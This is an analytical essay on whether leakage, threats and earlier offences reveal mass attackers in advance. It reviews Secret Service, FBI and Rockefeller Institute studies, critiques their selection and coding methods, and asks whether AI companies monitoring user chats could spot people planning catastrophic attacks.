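# Can earlier offences and disclosed intentions reveal mass attackers in advance?

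## What is threat assessment, and why might it apply to AI users?

Behavioural threat assessment is the practice of gathering information about a person who has caused concern, judging the risk that the person will attack someone, and managing that risk. Police departments, schools, universities and employers use it against targeted violence, in which the attacker chooses a person, group or place beforehand. It rests on a claim about mass attacks, which are attacks on several people in a public or semi-public place. The claim is that the attackers usually give warning signs beforehand, such as telling a friend what they intend to do, frightening a relative or getting into trouble with the police. If so, watching for these signs may identify people who are planning mass attacks.

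In *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?*, Lankford, Adkins and Madfis (2019) argue that nobody has to search the whole population for future public mass shooters, because in many cases the attackers "actually identify themselves". They acknowledge that such a search would look hopeless, since for every American who commits a public mass shooting, more than a million never will.

This idea might also apply to AI users, because people type their questions, grievances and plans into AI systems, and the companies that run these systems can often examine what users type. Some users engage in low-level misuse, which means breaking the rules in ways that could not themselves cause mass harm, such as fraud, harassment or violent threats. A company that watches for this misuse might also come across the very rare user who is planning a catastrophic attack, meaning one intended to kill far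 more people than a shooting can, for example with a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from research with other aims, and that research began with the protection of American presidents.

### From assassins to schools

The US Secret Service guards the president and other national leaders. In KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the psychologist Robert Fein recalls a group of incidents that alarmed the agency but never reached the news. In two of them, officers intercepted the would-be assassin before an attack. The agency's leaders wanted to know how such people behave, so Fein and a Secret Service agent, Bryan Vossekuil, spent five years studying them in the Exceptional Case Study Project.

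In *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, Fein and Vossekuil (1998) studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American public figure between 1949 and 1996. They collected police, court, medical and social-service records on the group and interviewed 24 of its members. They reported that no profile fitted the group, which included both men and women, ranged in age from 16 to 73, and was almost half college-educated. But their behavior was similar. Most had done several of the things an attack requires, such as choosing a target, learning where the target would be, getting a weapon and looking over the security.

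The project also found that, contrary to what had been assumed, none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had first sent the target a direct threat. Yet two-thirds of the attackers and near-attackers had told relatives, friends or colleagues that they were considering an attack, or had written about it in a diary. This doesn't show that threatening letters are harmless because, as Fein and Vossekuil point out, a prompt response may have stopped many letter-writers from going further, which would have kept them out of a study of attackers.

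Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, gave the field its central distinction between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats pose no threat, and some who pose a grave threat never make one. The paper opens with an example of the second kind. At a protest in Massachusetts in April 1993, a young man named John Salvi called the killer of an abortion doctor a hero but threatened nobody. The woman leading the protest mentioned him to a police officer. In December 1994, Salvi opened fire at two clinics, killing two people and wounding five.

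In *Threat Assessment*, Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) contrast the method with two older ways of judging whether someone is dangerous. Profiling looks for people who resemble the typical offender, so a profile of assassins as men would have excluded Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, who both tried to kill a president. Statistical prediction assigns a risk score from known risk factors. It works tolerably for common outcomes such as reoffending, but Borum and colleagues expected that it would never work for attacks as rare as school or workplace killings. Threat assessors instead ask the narrower question of whether a particular person has recently done things that suggest movement towards violence against a particular target.

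The Secret Service set up its National Threat Assessment Center in 1998 to develop the method and teach it to others, and Congress authorised the centre's work in 2000. *National Threat Assessment Center*, the agency's online history of the unit, describes how the method then moved into schools. The centre worked with the Department of Education to study 37 school attacks by 41 students, and in 2002 it published a version of the method adapted for teachers and local police.

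The FBI was studying school shootings at the same time, and its work supplied the term that now dominates the subject, "leakage". In *The School Shooter* (2000), O'Toole reviewed eighteen school shootings and foiled attempts and used the term for a recurring sign in which a student, intentionally or not, reveals clues to feelings, fantasies or intentions that may signal a coming act of violence. She defined it very broadly, to include boasts, poems, doodles and tattoos, as well as attempts to get a friend to buy ammunition on a pretext. One of her illustrations of violent themes is a boy who made a gun-shaped cake when told to bake something in home economics class.

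O'Toole wrote her list of signs for judging a student who had already made a threat. She emphatically warned against using it to pick future killers out of a student body, because many adolescents who will never hurt anyone show the same traits. Enthusiasts for threat assessment tend to omit this warning.

### The path to intended violence

The threat management writers Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston turned the findings about attackers' behaviour into a model called the path to intended violence. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) describes six stages of this path and uses the model to organise its findings on 171 American shootings.

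The path begins with a grievance. A person feels wronged, rightly or wrongly, by an employer, a school or a whole class of people. Nearly everyone has grievances, but a person on this path cannot stop dwelling on one. In the second stage, ideation, he comes to see violence as the way to settle it. He may fantasise about the act or begin to identify with earlier attackers. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* notes that many people have occasional or fleeting thoughts of violence when they feel wronged.

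Research and planning follow, as the person works out whom to attack, how, where and when. Preparation means getting ready to carry out the plan, for instance by buying weapons, practising with them, recording a message to leave behind or putting his affairs in order. In the probing stage (Calhoun and Weston call it "breach"), he tests his access to the target, perhaps with a dry run or by looking at the guards and doors. The last stage is the attack.

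The later stages are more telling, though few of the acts in them look sinister alone. In Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, Weston and Calhoun stress that most such behaviour is legal. Practice at a shooting range means little until one learns that the person has a deep grudge and has replaced the bullseye with a photograph of the person they resent.

Weston and Calhoun describe steps that an attacker must take. Schildkraut and colleagues apply the stages less strictly, which seems right, because people skip stages, go through two at once, move back or stop altogether. A man who attacks his own workplace, for example, has no need to scout it. Where Schildkraut and colleagues could establish how long the planning took, it ranged from a few hours on the day of the attack to several years, with an average of about ten months. George Sodini, who killed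 three women at a fitness centre near Pittsburgh in August 2009, had set out with loaded guns that January and turned back at the last minute. He recorded the failure on his blog, where he had been writing about his plan since at least November 2008. As his case shows, leakage can happen at any stage, from the first fantasy to the eve of the attack.

The model should be treated with considerable caution because researchers built it by working backwards from attacks. Fein and Vossekuil (1999), in *Assassination in the United States*, concluded that every case they studied was the end of an understandable and often discernible process. That was no doubt true for investigators who already knew how each case had ended, but a study of attackers cannot show how many people began the same process and abandoned it unnoticed.

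### Leakage, threats, concerning behaviour and earlier offences

A precursor is any earlier sign that someone could in principle have noticed. Writers on mass attacks count several kinds of precursor and do not always distinguish between them.

Leakage now usually means communicating to a third party, deliberately or not, thoughts, intentions or plans to do violence. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) added the third-party requirement to narrow O'Toole's first definition, which had covered almost any dark hint. The paper still counted diaries and blogs if a professional could have discovered them before the act. Estimates of how common leakage is depend heavily on the definition used.

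A direct threat is one made to the target or to the police. Meloy and O'Toole treat it as a separate sign, arguably the least important one in assassinations and mass murders because it so seldom precedes them. They make an exception for people who know each other well, and say that the closer the relationship between threatener and target, the more seriously the threat should be taken.

Concerning behaviour is broader than either and includes any conduct that worried the people who saw it, whether or not it mentioned violence or broke a law. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) advises communities to act on such behaviour without waiting for a specific threat, but acknowledges that some of this behaviour is constitutionally protected and that most people who show it will never attack anyone. An earlier offence is any crime the person committed before the attack,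 whether or not it was related to the attack.

In an invented case, a warehouse dismisses a man who was convicted two years earlier of punching a neighbour, which is the earlier offence. After the dismissal he stops sleeping, talks only about his old supervisor and smashes a chair in front of his sister, who becomes afraid of him. These are concerning behaviours. In May he tells a friend that he will go back and "finish the lot of them", which is leakage. In June he writes to the supervisor, "You have a week left", which is a direct threat. The categories overlap, since the letter is probably also a crime and the remark should also have worried the friend.

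In the story, the court knows about the conviction, the sister has seen the rage, the friend has heard the plan and the supervisor has the letter, but nobody knows all of it. Meloy and O'Toole found that information was scattered in the same way in real cases, where a relative might see the guns at home and a colleague might hear the talk at work. Much of a threat assessor's job is to bring the pieces together, and assessors have a longer checklist than these four. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) use eight "warning behaviours": leakage, direct threats, steps along the pathway, fixation on a person or cause, identification with soldiers or past attackers, a first violent act as a test of nerve, a burst of activity around the target, and a growing sense that no other way out is left. They also state that threat assessment does not work against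 a person who gives no discernible sign beforehand.

### From the bystander to the AI company

Suppose the man in the story also uses an AI chatbot. If he asks it to make the letter to his supervisor more frightening, and on another evening tells it what he told his friend, the company that runs the chatbot becomes another bystander.

An automated monitor might in some respects be better than a friend at responding to leakage, the disclosure of an intent to attack. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained person who hears leakage the weak link, because such people so often tell themselves that it was a joke or that they were too busy to do anything. A monitor has no friendship to protect and does not get embarrassed. But it has much less information than a friend who has known the speaker for years and can tell whether he often talks this way. Meloy and O'Toole warn that anyone who evaluates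 a single instance of leakage without looking for other signs will probably get the assessment wrong, and a single instance may be all that a company has.

A deeper difference is that threat assessment in its original form starts when somebody reports a person, while monitoring starts with every user, nearly all of them harmless, and tries to find anyone who poses a threat. This is close to the use that O'Toole warned against. How far false alarms would outnumber true ones is a large, separate question.

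Weston and Calhoun say a working system has to do three things: detect, report and act. For AI users, it helps to divide the work further, which gives the optimistic argument five steps.

1. A precursor exists. Before the attack, the person says or does something that another party could notice.
2. It appears in the person's use of AI. A remark in a bar does not help a company that sees only chats.
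3. Someone monitors that system. A model that runs on the user's own computer may have no monitor at all.
4. The monitor picks the precursor out from everything else that users type.
5. Someone acts on it in time, and in a way that stops the attack. The company might close the account, or it might make a referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative.

The chance that this route stops a given would-be attacker is the product of the links, each conditional on those before it:

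P(stopped) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given that". So the second factor is the share of attackers with some precursor who reveal one in their AI use, not the share of all attackers who use AI. The third is the share of that smaller group who do so on a monitored system, and each later factor is likewise a share of the group before it.

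The conditions are easy to overlook and can change the answer in either direction. Attackers who talk freely to friends may also be the ones who confide in chatbots, in which case multiplying the overall rates would make the route look worse than it is. Or the most capable planners may deliberately choose systems that nobody watches, in which case a detection rate measured on careless users would greatly overstate how well the monitor catches these planners.

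The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so even a superb detector is no use against people whose AI use never passes through it. The formula also covers only one route. If the police have already stopped the man because the friend in the bar called them, the chatbot company's report adds nothing, however accurate it is. Finally, the formula leaves out harmless users, although any real monitor will flag some of them.

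## How often do mass attackers reveal their intentions?

Researchers have studied the first of these five steps, the existence of a precursor, far more than the others. Their figures for leakage range from under half of attackers to 86%, but the highest figure covers only attackers selected because they had shown warning signs. Studies that did not select attackers this way found leakage in roughly half of them, and only about a fifth of attackers are known to have spoken of a mass shooting.

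### The main studies

The U.S. Secret Service studied 173 mass attacks in the United States between 2016 and 2020 that each harmed at least three people besides the attacker. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks involved guns, and most of the rest involved knives or vehicles. Of the 180 attackers, 136 (76%) had behaved in a way that worried someone or had communicated something concerning.

That 76% covers much more than leakage. It includes people who frightened their neighbours without ever speaking of violence. The agency found concerning communications for 119 of the 180 attackers (66%), but these include remarks such as one attacker's that he felt he was losing his mind. It found direct or indirect threats to harm somebody for 76 attackers (42%). The agency did not use leakage as a category, but the share of leakers in its sample probably lies between 42% and 66%.

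The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covered fewer attackers but had better records. It started from the FBI's list of 160 "active shooter" incidents from 2000 to 2013. An active shooter is someone killing or trying to kill people in a populated area, with no minimum number of victims. The researchers kept the 63 cases in which police files held enough background material, such as interviews with relatives and school records, and excluded shootings that looked spontaneous, such as fights that got out of hand. Two coders read each file independently and gave a definite answer to a question only when the file supported it. According to ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter*, an account of the study for security professionals, 56% of the 63 attackers had leaked violent intentions.

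Those 63 shooters killed more people on average than the others on the FBI's list, more often attacked schools or places of worship, and more often killed themselves. Leaving out spontaneous attacks also raises the rate somewhat, because someone who starts shooting during a fight has no plan to reveal beforehand.

James Silver, who led the FBI study, had already reached almost the same result with John Horgan and Paul Gill. They found leakage among 58% of 115 public mass murderers between 1990 and 2014. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) knew of no larger study of the subject when they wrote *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*.

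Peterson and colleagues then examined a longer period and found a lower rate. Their database covers American public shootings between 1966 and 2019 in which the attacker killed at least four people. Of the 170 perpetrators, 79 (46.5%) had told a third party they intended to do harm. Only 35 of those 79, or about one in five of all the perpetrators, are known to have threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had threatened violence in more general terms.

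### The Rockefeller Institute's 85.7%

In June 2026 the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research centre in New York State, published a far higher figure, from the study of 171 shootings by Schildkraut and colleagues. Of the 175 perpetrators, 150 (85.7%) had leaked their intentions.

The team had started from a longer list. It had identified 370 mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024, counting attacks with multiple victims, killed or injured, and leaving out gang violence and terrorism. From these it kept the 171 in which it had found warning behaviours and communications. An appendix gives the number of perpetrators in all 370 shootings as 378, and with that number anyone can redo the calculation:

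- 150 ÷ 175 = 85.7% of the perpetrators in the selected shootings
- 150 ÷ 378 = 39.7% of the perpetrators in all the shootings

The second percentage is a minimum. It counts all 203 perpetrators outside the sample as not having leaked, although the team only lacked documented warning signs for them. Some probably told a friend who never came forward or whose statement is in an unreleased police file. Further research could add leakers to the 150 but would be unlikely to remove many.

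The true figure is above 40%, but we don't know by how much. For it to match the FBI study's 56%, about 62 of the 203 excluded perpetrators, or three in ten, would have to have leaked their intentions without this appearing in the team's records. That seems quite possible. For it to reach 85.7%, about 174 of them would have to have done so, which would mean that shooters with no documented warning signs leaked just as often as those the team selected for having them.

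Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi confirm in *Data User Guide and Methodology Documentation* that a case could enter the behavioural data only with documented evidence of communications or behaviours before the attack. They tell users to treat the data as a subset of shootings, not a census. For the inclusion rule they cite Greene-Colozzi's doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating the Harm of Public Mass Shooting Incidents Through Situational Crime Prevention* (2022). The dissertation covers shootings from 1966 to 2019, so it cannot have supplied the 28 cases in the sample that date from 2020 or later. Its main finding on warning signs is that public mass shooters fell into three groups with different probabilities of showing them, which is a reason not to apply one rate to everybody.

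Schildkraut and colleagues disclose the selection in the first sentence of their summary. But the summary's line on leakage refers simply to "a majority of perpetrators", and publicity for the report repeated the percentage in much the same form. In their conclusion, they go further and describe mass shootings as typically preceded by observable signs. The sample can't support that claim because its cases were chosen for having such signs. It is much better evidence of what leakage looks like when it occurs and who hears it.

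### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Secret Service | 180, from 2016 to 2020 | Concerning communications of any kind | 66% |
| Silver and colleagues, for the FBI | 63, from 2000 to 2013 | Leakage of violent intentions | 56% |
| Silver, Horgan and Gill | 115, from 1990 to 2014 | Leakage | 58% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170, from 1966 to 2019 | Intent to do harm, told to a third party | 46.5% |
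| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 selected from 378, from 1999 to 2024 | Violent thoughts, intentions or plans | 85.7% of those selected, at least 40% of all |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. Schildkraut and colleagues recorded what each leaker had talked about, and their categories include suicide, a fascination with guns and cruelty to animals. Only 70 of the 175 leakers, or 19% of all 378 perpetrators, had spoken of killing people in a mass shooting. That is close to the 21% of shooters in Peterson and colleagues' data who had specifically threatened a shooting, although the two teams' headline figures are almost forty points apart. The similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had studied different crimes, since their periods overlap by two decades and many of the same shootings must appear in both databases.

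Private writings raise a similar difficulty. The U.S. Secret Service found that 40 attackers left journals, videos, manifestos or suicide notes that nobody else saw before the attack. It separated these from communications other people had observed. Meloy and O'Toole's looser definition includes some diaries, so some of the 40 would count as leakers under it.

Findings about leakage depend on a study's records as much as on its definitions. The FBI's researchers chose police files for their completeness, while Peterson and colleagues relied on public material about crimes going back to 1966. They point out that the press covers some shootings much more thoroughly than others. Shootings at schools, and those with younger victims or higher death tolls, tend to attract more attention. In their data, shooters who leaked killed 8.5 people on average, against 6.1 for those who did not. Leakers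 may really be more dangerous, or reporters may dig harder after a worse attack and so find more leakage.

Peterson and colleagues coded leakage as either yes (79 shooters) or no (91), so a shooter about whom little is known counts as one who told nobody. They acknowledge that some of the 91 may have leaked without the public learning of it, so their figure of 46.5% is probably too low.

The Rockefeller team coded a behaviour as present if it had evidence for it, absent if it had positive evidence against it, and missing otherwise. Positive evidence of absence is very rare. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi's *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (2026) lists a history of domestic violence as present for 42 perpetrators, absent for none, and missing for 133. Leakage is no easier to rule out, because researchers cannot prove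 that a dead perpetrator never told anyone about his plans.

The selection of cases inflates this method's percentages when they are applied to mass shooters in general. The data guide calls the estimates conservative, which is a fair description of the coding, since an undocumented behaviour never counts as present. For leakage, however, the selection effect is clearly larger than the coding effect.

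Hindsight also pushes the numbers up. After an attack, investigators ask everyone who knew the attacker what he used to say, and people search their memories for remarks that now seem to fit. The U.S. Secret Service describes a 24-year-old who killed nine people in a bar district in August 2019. Ten years earlier, he had written a "hit list" and a "rape list" of classmates and had texted one of them to a girl whose name was on it. That message would have alarmed anyone at the time. In the year before the attack, he also sang in a band whose lyrics were full of sexual violence. His bandmates considered the lyrics a joke but believed he took them seriously. If he had never attacked anyone, few people would describe those songs as a communication of intent.

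These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to determine their net effect. A reasonable estimate is that about half of mass attackers communicate some violent intention to another person beforehand. The true share could be ten or fifteen percentage points higher, because many such disclosures probably go unrecorded.

### What attackers reveal, to whom and how

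Most leakage takes place in conversation. Among the 175 perpetrators in the Rockefeller sample, 121 (69%) leaked by speaking or texting to another person, according to Schildkraut and colleagues. The next most common channel was general online posts, used by 55 perpetrators (31%). Twenty-nine sent an online message to a particular person, 23 leaked in writings such as letters or class assignments, and 18 leaked through artwork. Perpetrators could use more than one channel, and at least one used six. Fewer than half of the perpetrators leaked online, even if the two online groups did not overlap.

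Other samples show the same preference for leaking in person. Of the 79 leakers whom Peterson and colleagues identified, 52 leaked in person and only 10 online, though many of those shootings happened before social media existed. Social media was available to the more recent attackers studied by the U.S. Secret Service, but fewer than a quarter of them are known to have communicated anything concerning online.

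The internet does not seem to have made leakage much more common, although it gave attackers a new place to talk. In the data of Peterson and colleagues, 43.5% of shooters before 1999 had leaked their intentions, compared with 48.5% from 1999 onwards, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Attackers may mostly have used the newer channels for remarks that people would once have made aloud. Better records of recent crimes could also account for the small rise.

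The people who hear leakage usually know the attacker. In the Rockefeller sample, friends whom the perpetrator knew in person heard it in 37 cases, parents or guardians in 35, co-workers in 33, and former partners and classmates in 21 each. Strangers and mental health workers each heard it in 18. Where Schildkraut and colleagues could identify the audience, it included 2.4 of these categories on average, but in four out of ten cases it included only one. The team counted categories rather than individuals, so "classmates" could mean one classmate or thirty. Observers told someone else about the leakage of only 66 of the 175 perpetrators.

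The shooters in Peterson and colleagues' study were mostly adults, and they revealed their intentions to a slightly different set of people. Co-workers or bosses were the most common, with 15 cases, followed by wives or girlfriends with 14. Five shooters had told a bartender or a waitress, more than had told a mental health professional (three) or the police (two).

Leakage seldom amounts to a plan. Nearly two-thirds of the 175 perpetrators in the Rockefeller sample made some kind of threat, and 76 made what Schildkraut and colleagues call a direct threat, an explicit statement about a specific act and target, whoever hears it. A student who tells a friend that he will shoot people at their school tomorrow has made a direct threat, even if he has sent nothing to the school or the police. Fifty perpetrators, including some who also made direct threats, made veiled threats, which hint at harm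 without stating it. The researchers' example is "People like you won't be around much longer."

Attackers reveal the place or time even less often. The U.S. Secret Service identified 41 attackers who had threatened the person or group they later attacked. Thirty of them had spoken of killing, but only 16 (9% of all 180 attackers) had mentioned where and only 14 (8%) had mentioned when.

One of the exceptions was an attacker who belonged to an online chat group whose members discussed school attacks. He told the group that he would kill his father and attack a school the following day, and he did both. About two and a half hours before the school attack, he told them exactly when he would leave the house. Anyone monitoring the group would have known the target and the date and had a little time to respond, but such cases are a small part of the total.

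Many other warnings are less useful because they come very early or very late. Of the 119 attackers with concerning communications, 65 made their first more than two years before the attack, when it would have been hard to tell what it meant. Seventy-seven made their most recent one in the last thirty days before the attack, including 44 on the day itself. One man posted "I'm going in" five minutes before he attacked a synagogue.

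The 41 attackers who threatened their eventual targets make up 23% of the sample. In the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, by contrast, none of the 43 attackers of public figures had first threatened the target directly. Two differences help reconcile these results. In the later study, the agency also counted threats against whole groups, such as classmates, Jewish people or police officers, and someone can threaten a group at length without any member hearing it. Many mass attackers also have personal quarrels with their victims. About a third of the attacks had specific targets, often a partner, relative or colleague, and people threaten those they know more readily than they threaten a president. In both studies, someone who waited for a threat to reach the target would have missed most of the attackers.

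### Younger attackers leak more

About half of mass shooters reveal their intentions beforehand, but the rate is much higher among the young. Peterson and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under had done so, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones, or 41%. Among shooters at schools below college level, 12 of 13 had. They also cite the Secret Service's early study of 37 school attacks, which found that at least one other person knew about the attack beforehand in 81% of cases.

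The Rockefeller figures show the same pattern, although Schildkraut and colleagues did not present them for this purpose. Their appendix gives the ages of perpetrators in the selected sample and in the full list, and comparing the two shows how often the team found warning signs at each age. The team found them for 38 of the 55 perpetrators under 20 (69%) and 25 of the 75 aged 50 or over (33%). It also found them for 42 of 61 school shootings (69%) and 43 of 101 workplace shootings (43%).

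People who attack colleges behave more like other adult attackers than like school shooters. *Trends and Recommendations* (Densley and Peterson, 2026) examined 20 active shooter incidents at American colleges and universities between 2000 and 2025. The shooters' median age was 26.5. Seventeen of the 20 had planned the attack, but only 3 (15%) had communicated their plans, compared with 54% of shooters in schools for younger pupils. The 15% figure is very uncertain because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%). Peterson's earlier study, which was limited to attacks with at least four deaths and went back to 1966, recorded leakage for 4 of 9 college shooters.

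Densley and Peterson also looked at twelve campus killings by staff or faculty members, only three of which were active shooter incidents. None of the twelve killers had revealed their intentions beforehand. One was a biology professor who shot three colleagues dead at a faculty meeting in 2010 after the university denied her tenure. Any warning signs in this group appeared in performance reviews, complaints to personnel departments and workplace disputes.

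Part of the age gap may again come from the records. Teenagers spend their days among classmates and teachers whom investigators can easily find and interview, and the press covers school shootings closely. A man of 55 who lives alone has fewer people to tell and leaves fewer witnesses. But this seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 86% against 41%. The gap matters for identifying mass attackers in advance, because someone with the training to attempt a catastrophic attack is much more likely to be an adult professional than a schoolboy.

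### A cry for help or a bid for fame?

Researchers have tested two main explanations for why attackers tell other people about their plans. One is that the attacker is in despair and half hopes that somebody will intervene. The other is that he wants attention and begins seeking it by talking about the attack.

Peterson and colleagues compared shooters who leaked their plans with those who did not, using logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with leakage while holding the others constant. The odds of leaking, meaning the number of shooters who leaked divided by the number who did not, were 7.0 times as high among those who had ever received counselling as among those who had not. They were 3.7 times as high among shooters who had been suicidal before the shooting as among those who had not. The researchers found no association between leakage and the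 factors they used to represent fame-seeking, and concluded that leakage is best understood as a cry for help.

In the raw counts, shooters with a history of counselling were about twice as likely to leak as the rest, not seven times as likely, as the odds ratio of 7.0 might suggest. Of the 49 with that history, 36 (73%) had leaked, compared with just over a third of the others. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for counselling runs from 2.0 to 24.8, and the one for suicidality starts at 1.0, which would mean no association.

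The counselling result has a more serious problem. Peterson and colleagues treated missing information about mental health as a "no", and a shooter with no recorded leakage was also a "no". This can create an association between counselling and leakage where none exists. Suppose that 60% of 200 shooters leaked, half had counselling, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that good records exist for only 100 of them. Among those 100, researchers will find 50 who had counselling and 50 who did not, with 30 in each group having leaked. They will record the other 100 as having neither leaked nor had counselling. The combined data will then show leakage by 30 of the 50 shooters with counselling and 30 of the 150 without it, an odds ratio of 6.

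The invented example exaggerates the effect because real records are not divided so neatly. Thin records also can't explain everything that Peterson and colleagues found. Patchy information should have raised the odds ratio for shooters whose crimes were driven by psychosis, but they were *less* likely to leak, with an odds ratio of 0.3. It should also have inflated the link between leaking and fame-seeking, but the team found no such link after allowing for other factors. So the cry-for-help explanation probably has some truth to it, though less than an odds ratio of 7.0 suggests.

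The evidence against fame-seeking is weaker than it looks, because only 12 of the 170 shooters had fame recorded as a motive. Eight of those 12 had leaked their intentions, a higher rate than among the other shooters, but the group is too small for this to be conclusive.

A larger study suggests the opposite. Hagy's *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, a 2026 brief from the research organisation CNA, used a database of 319 people who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, excluding Islamist attackers. Offenders who sought fame were about three times as likely as others to have leaked, and those obsessed with mass violence about seven times as likely. These figures use the narrower of Hagy's two definitions of leakage. The broader one includes even displaying extremist symbols.

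The narrow definition still covers the use of social media during the attack, such as livestreaming, along with warnings, threats and announcements. An attacker who wants to be famous is very likely to stream his attack, but the stream gives no advance warning. This alone would produce some link between fame-seeking and "leakage", and Hagy does not report how much of the link remains when such use is excluded. Hagy also filled gaps in the data with the most common value for each variable. For any trait that most offenders lack, that value is "no", so thin records are a problem here too. The offenders were also terrorists, and the database included attacks regardless of how many people they hurt, so these offenders may have little in common with the shooters whom Peterson and colleagues studied.

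Ordinary anger may explain some leakage better than a wish for rescue or celebrity does. Knowt's *Foreshadowing Targeted Violence*, a set of study notes on the paper by Silver, Horgan and Gill, lists a grievance against a person or entity as a significant predictor of leakage. A man who is furious with his employer, for example, may threaten violence out of anger alone.

A person's motive for revealing his intentions affects who is likely to hear them. Someone who wants help has a reason to speak privately, perhaps long before he has decided anything, and Peterson and colleagues warn that expelling or prosecuting such a person could make matters worse. An attacker seeking fame needs an audience, but he may not announce his plan until it is too late to stop him. The same person can have both motives. Hagy describes a Maryland teenager whom police arrested in April 2024 over a document outlining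 two school shootings, in which he wrote of wanting fame and a record number of victims. He had earlier been in hospital because of homicidal thoughts and a preoccupation with school shootings. He told someone he had met there about the document, and that person went to the police.

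## Do mass attackers start with lesser offences?

Police often have a record of an earlier offence already, whereas they learn of a remark to a friend only if the friend reports it. Nearly two-thirds of recent mass attackers in the United States had a criminal history of some kind, which has encouraged the idea that police could find future attackers among petty offenders. But a record on its own raises the risk of a mass attack very little, because a large minority of American men have also been arrested.

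### What the attackers' records contain

The U.S. Secret Service found that 115 of the 180 attackers it studied (64%) had a criminal history, excluding minor traffic violations. It counted arrests and charges, so some of these attackers may never have been convicted. 103 attackers (57%) had a history of non-violent offences such as theft, fraud or trespassing, and 68 (38%) had a history of violent ones such as assault, robbery or domestic violence. The agency uses "non-violent" loosely, including home invasion and threatening people in that category.

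Police records omit many of the attackers' earlier crimes. According to the agency, 77 attackers (43%) had committed crimes that never led to a charge, an arrest or any contact with the police, and about half of them had been violent at home. At least 12 of the 77 must also have had a record for something else, because 115 of the 180 attackers had a record. Another 22 attackers had met the police only in other ways, such as when officers served an eviction notice or checked on their welfare. Adding these 22 to the 115 with a record gives 137 attackers (76%) with some known history with the police.

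Schildkraut and colleagues' study for the Rockefeller Institute used a stricter test, counting only convictions and alternatives to conviction such as diversion programmes. They verified that 52 of their 175 perpetrators (29.7%) had a criminal history and 48 (27.4%) had none, but could not determine whether the other 75 had one. The true share with a criminal history in their sample could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 73%.

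In the Rockefeller study, 112 perpetrators (64.0%) had earlier contact with the police. The match with the Secret Service's 64% is a coincidence, because the Rockefeller figure includes traffic offences, welfare checks and witness interviews. Its nearest Secret Service equivalent is the 76%. Selecting cases for their warning signs probably raised the Rockefeller figure, since a call to the police about someone's alarming behaviour is both a warning sign and a police contact.

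In a separate 2026 brief on mass public shootings as a whole, Densley and Peterson report that 58% of 202 shooters since 1966 had earlier contact with the criminal justice system. They also advise local governments to rely on cooperation more than arrest because "most potential attackers lack a criminal record". Both statements can be true, since contact may not leave a criminal record and most potential attackers never attack, but they give no figure for the share of potential attackers who lack a record.

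### Escalation, versatility and coincidence

Such figures might support any of three claims, each of which would need different evidence. People often cite the figures as though they showed one of these, that attackers work their way up from small crimes to large ones.

Escalation means that a person's offences grow more serious over time, with the attack as the next step. To show this, researchers would need dated offence histories that rise in seriousness, and rise more often for attackers than for other offenders. Versatility means that people who commit serious offences also commit petty ones, in no particular order. The evidence would be mixed records and a higher share of serious offenders among people who commit a petty offence than among people who don't. Coincidence means that many attackers have records because many people do. Researchers could rule this out only by comparing attackers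 with similar men who never attacked anyone.

The Secret Service's figures offer little evidence that mass attackers escalate from lesser offences. Of the 115 attackers with a criminal history, 74 had faced a charge in the five years before the attack and 35 in the last year. If the agency dated every charge, the other 41 had gone at least five years without one. Most gunmen also had no record of serious crime. Of the 133 attackers who used firearms, 27 had a felony conviction or an open felony indictment that barred them from having a gun. However, the agency does not publish the order of each attacker's offences, and some attackers could have escalated through crimes that police never heard about, especially at home.

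The evidence is stronger for versatility, the tendency to commit different kinds of offence. Of the 115 attackers with a record, 103 had non-violent offences and 68 had violent ones, so at least 56 had both. That is at least four in five of those with a violent offence on record.

One of the agency's cases is a 45-year-old doctor who opened fire in June 2017 at a hospital where he had worked, killing one person and injuring six. Police had arrested him three times in his thirties, after he kicked down a girlfriend's door, sexually assaulted a woman in the street and used a mirror to look up women's skirts. He passed the hospital's background check because he had pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. Six months after it hired him, he resigned to avoid dismissal for harassing and threatening behaviour, and at one point he said he would come back and shoot people. That threat was a much better guide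 to what he would do than his arrests, which were for varied offences that did not escalate towards a mass shooting.

### Self-selection policing

The psychologist Jason Roach and the criminologist Ken Pease have tried to base a police method on offenders' versatility. Their book *Self-Selection Policing* (2016) proposes that officers look more closely at anyone they catch committing certain minor offences, known as trigger offences. This is the closest police equivalent to the idea that low-level misuse of an AI system might expose someone planning a catastrophic attack.

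Roach (2007), in *Those who do big bad things also usually do little bad things*, cites two serial killers whom police identified through minor offences. The "Yorkshire Ripper" was driving with false number plates, and the "Son of Sam" had parked beside a fire hydrant. This method is appealing partly because it relies on what people do. Chenery, Henshaw and Pease (1999) give the example that tattoos may be more common among prolific offenders but would be an unfair reason to investigate anyone, whereas an illegally parked car justifies official attention anyway.

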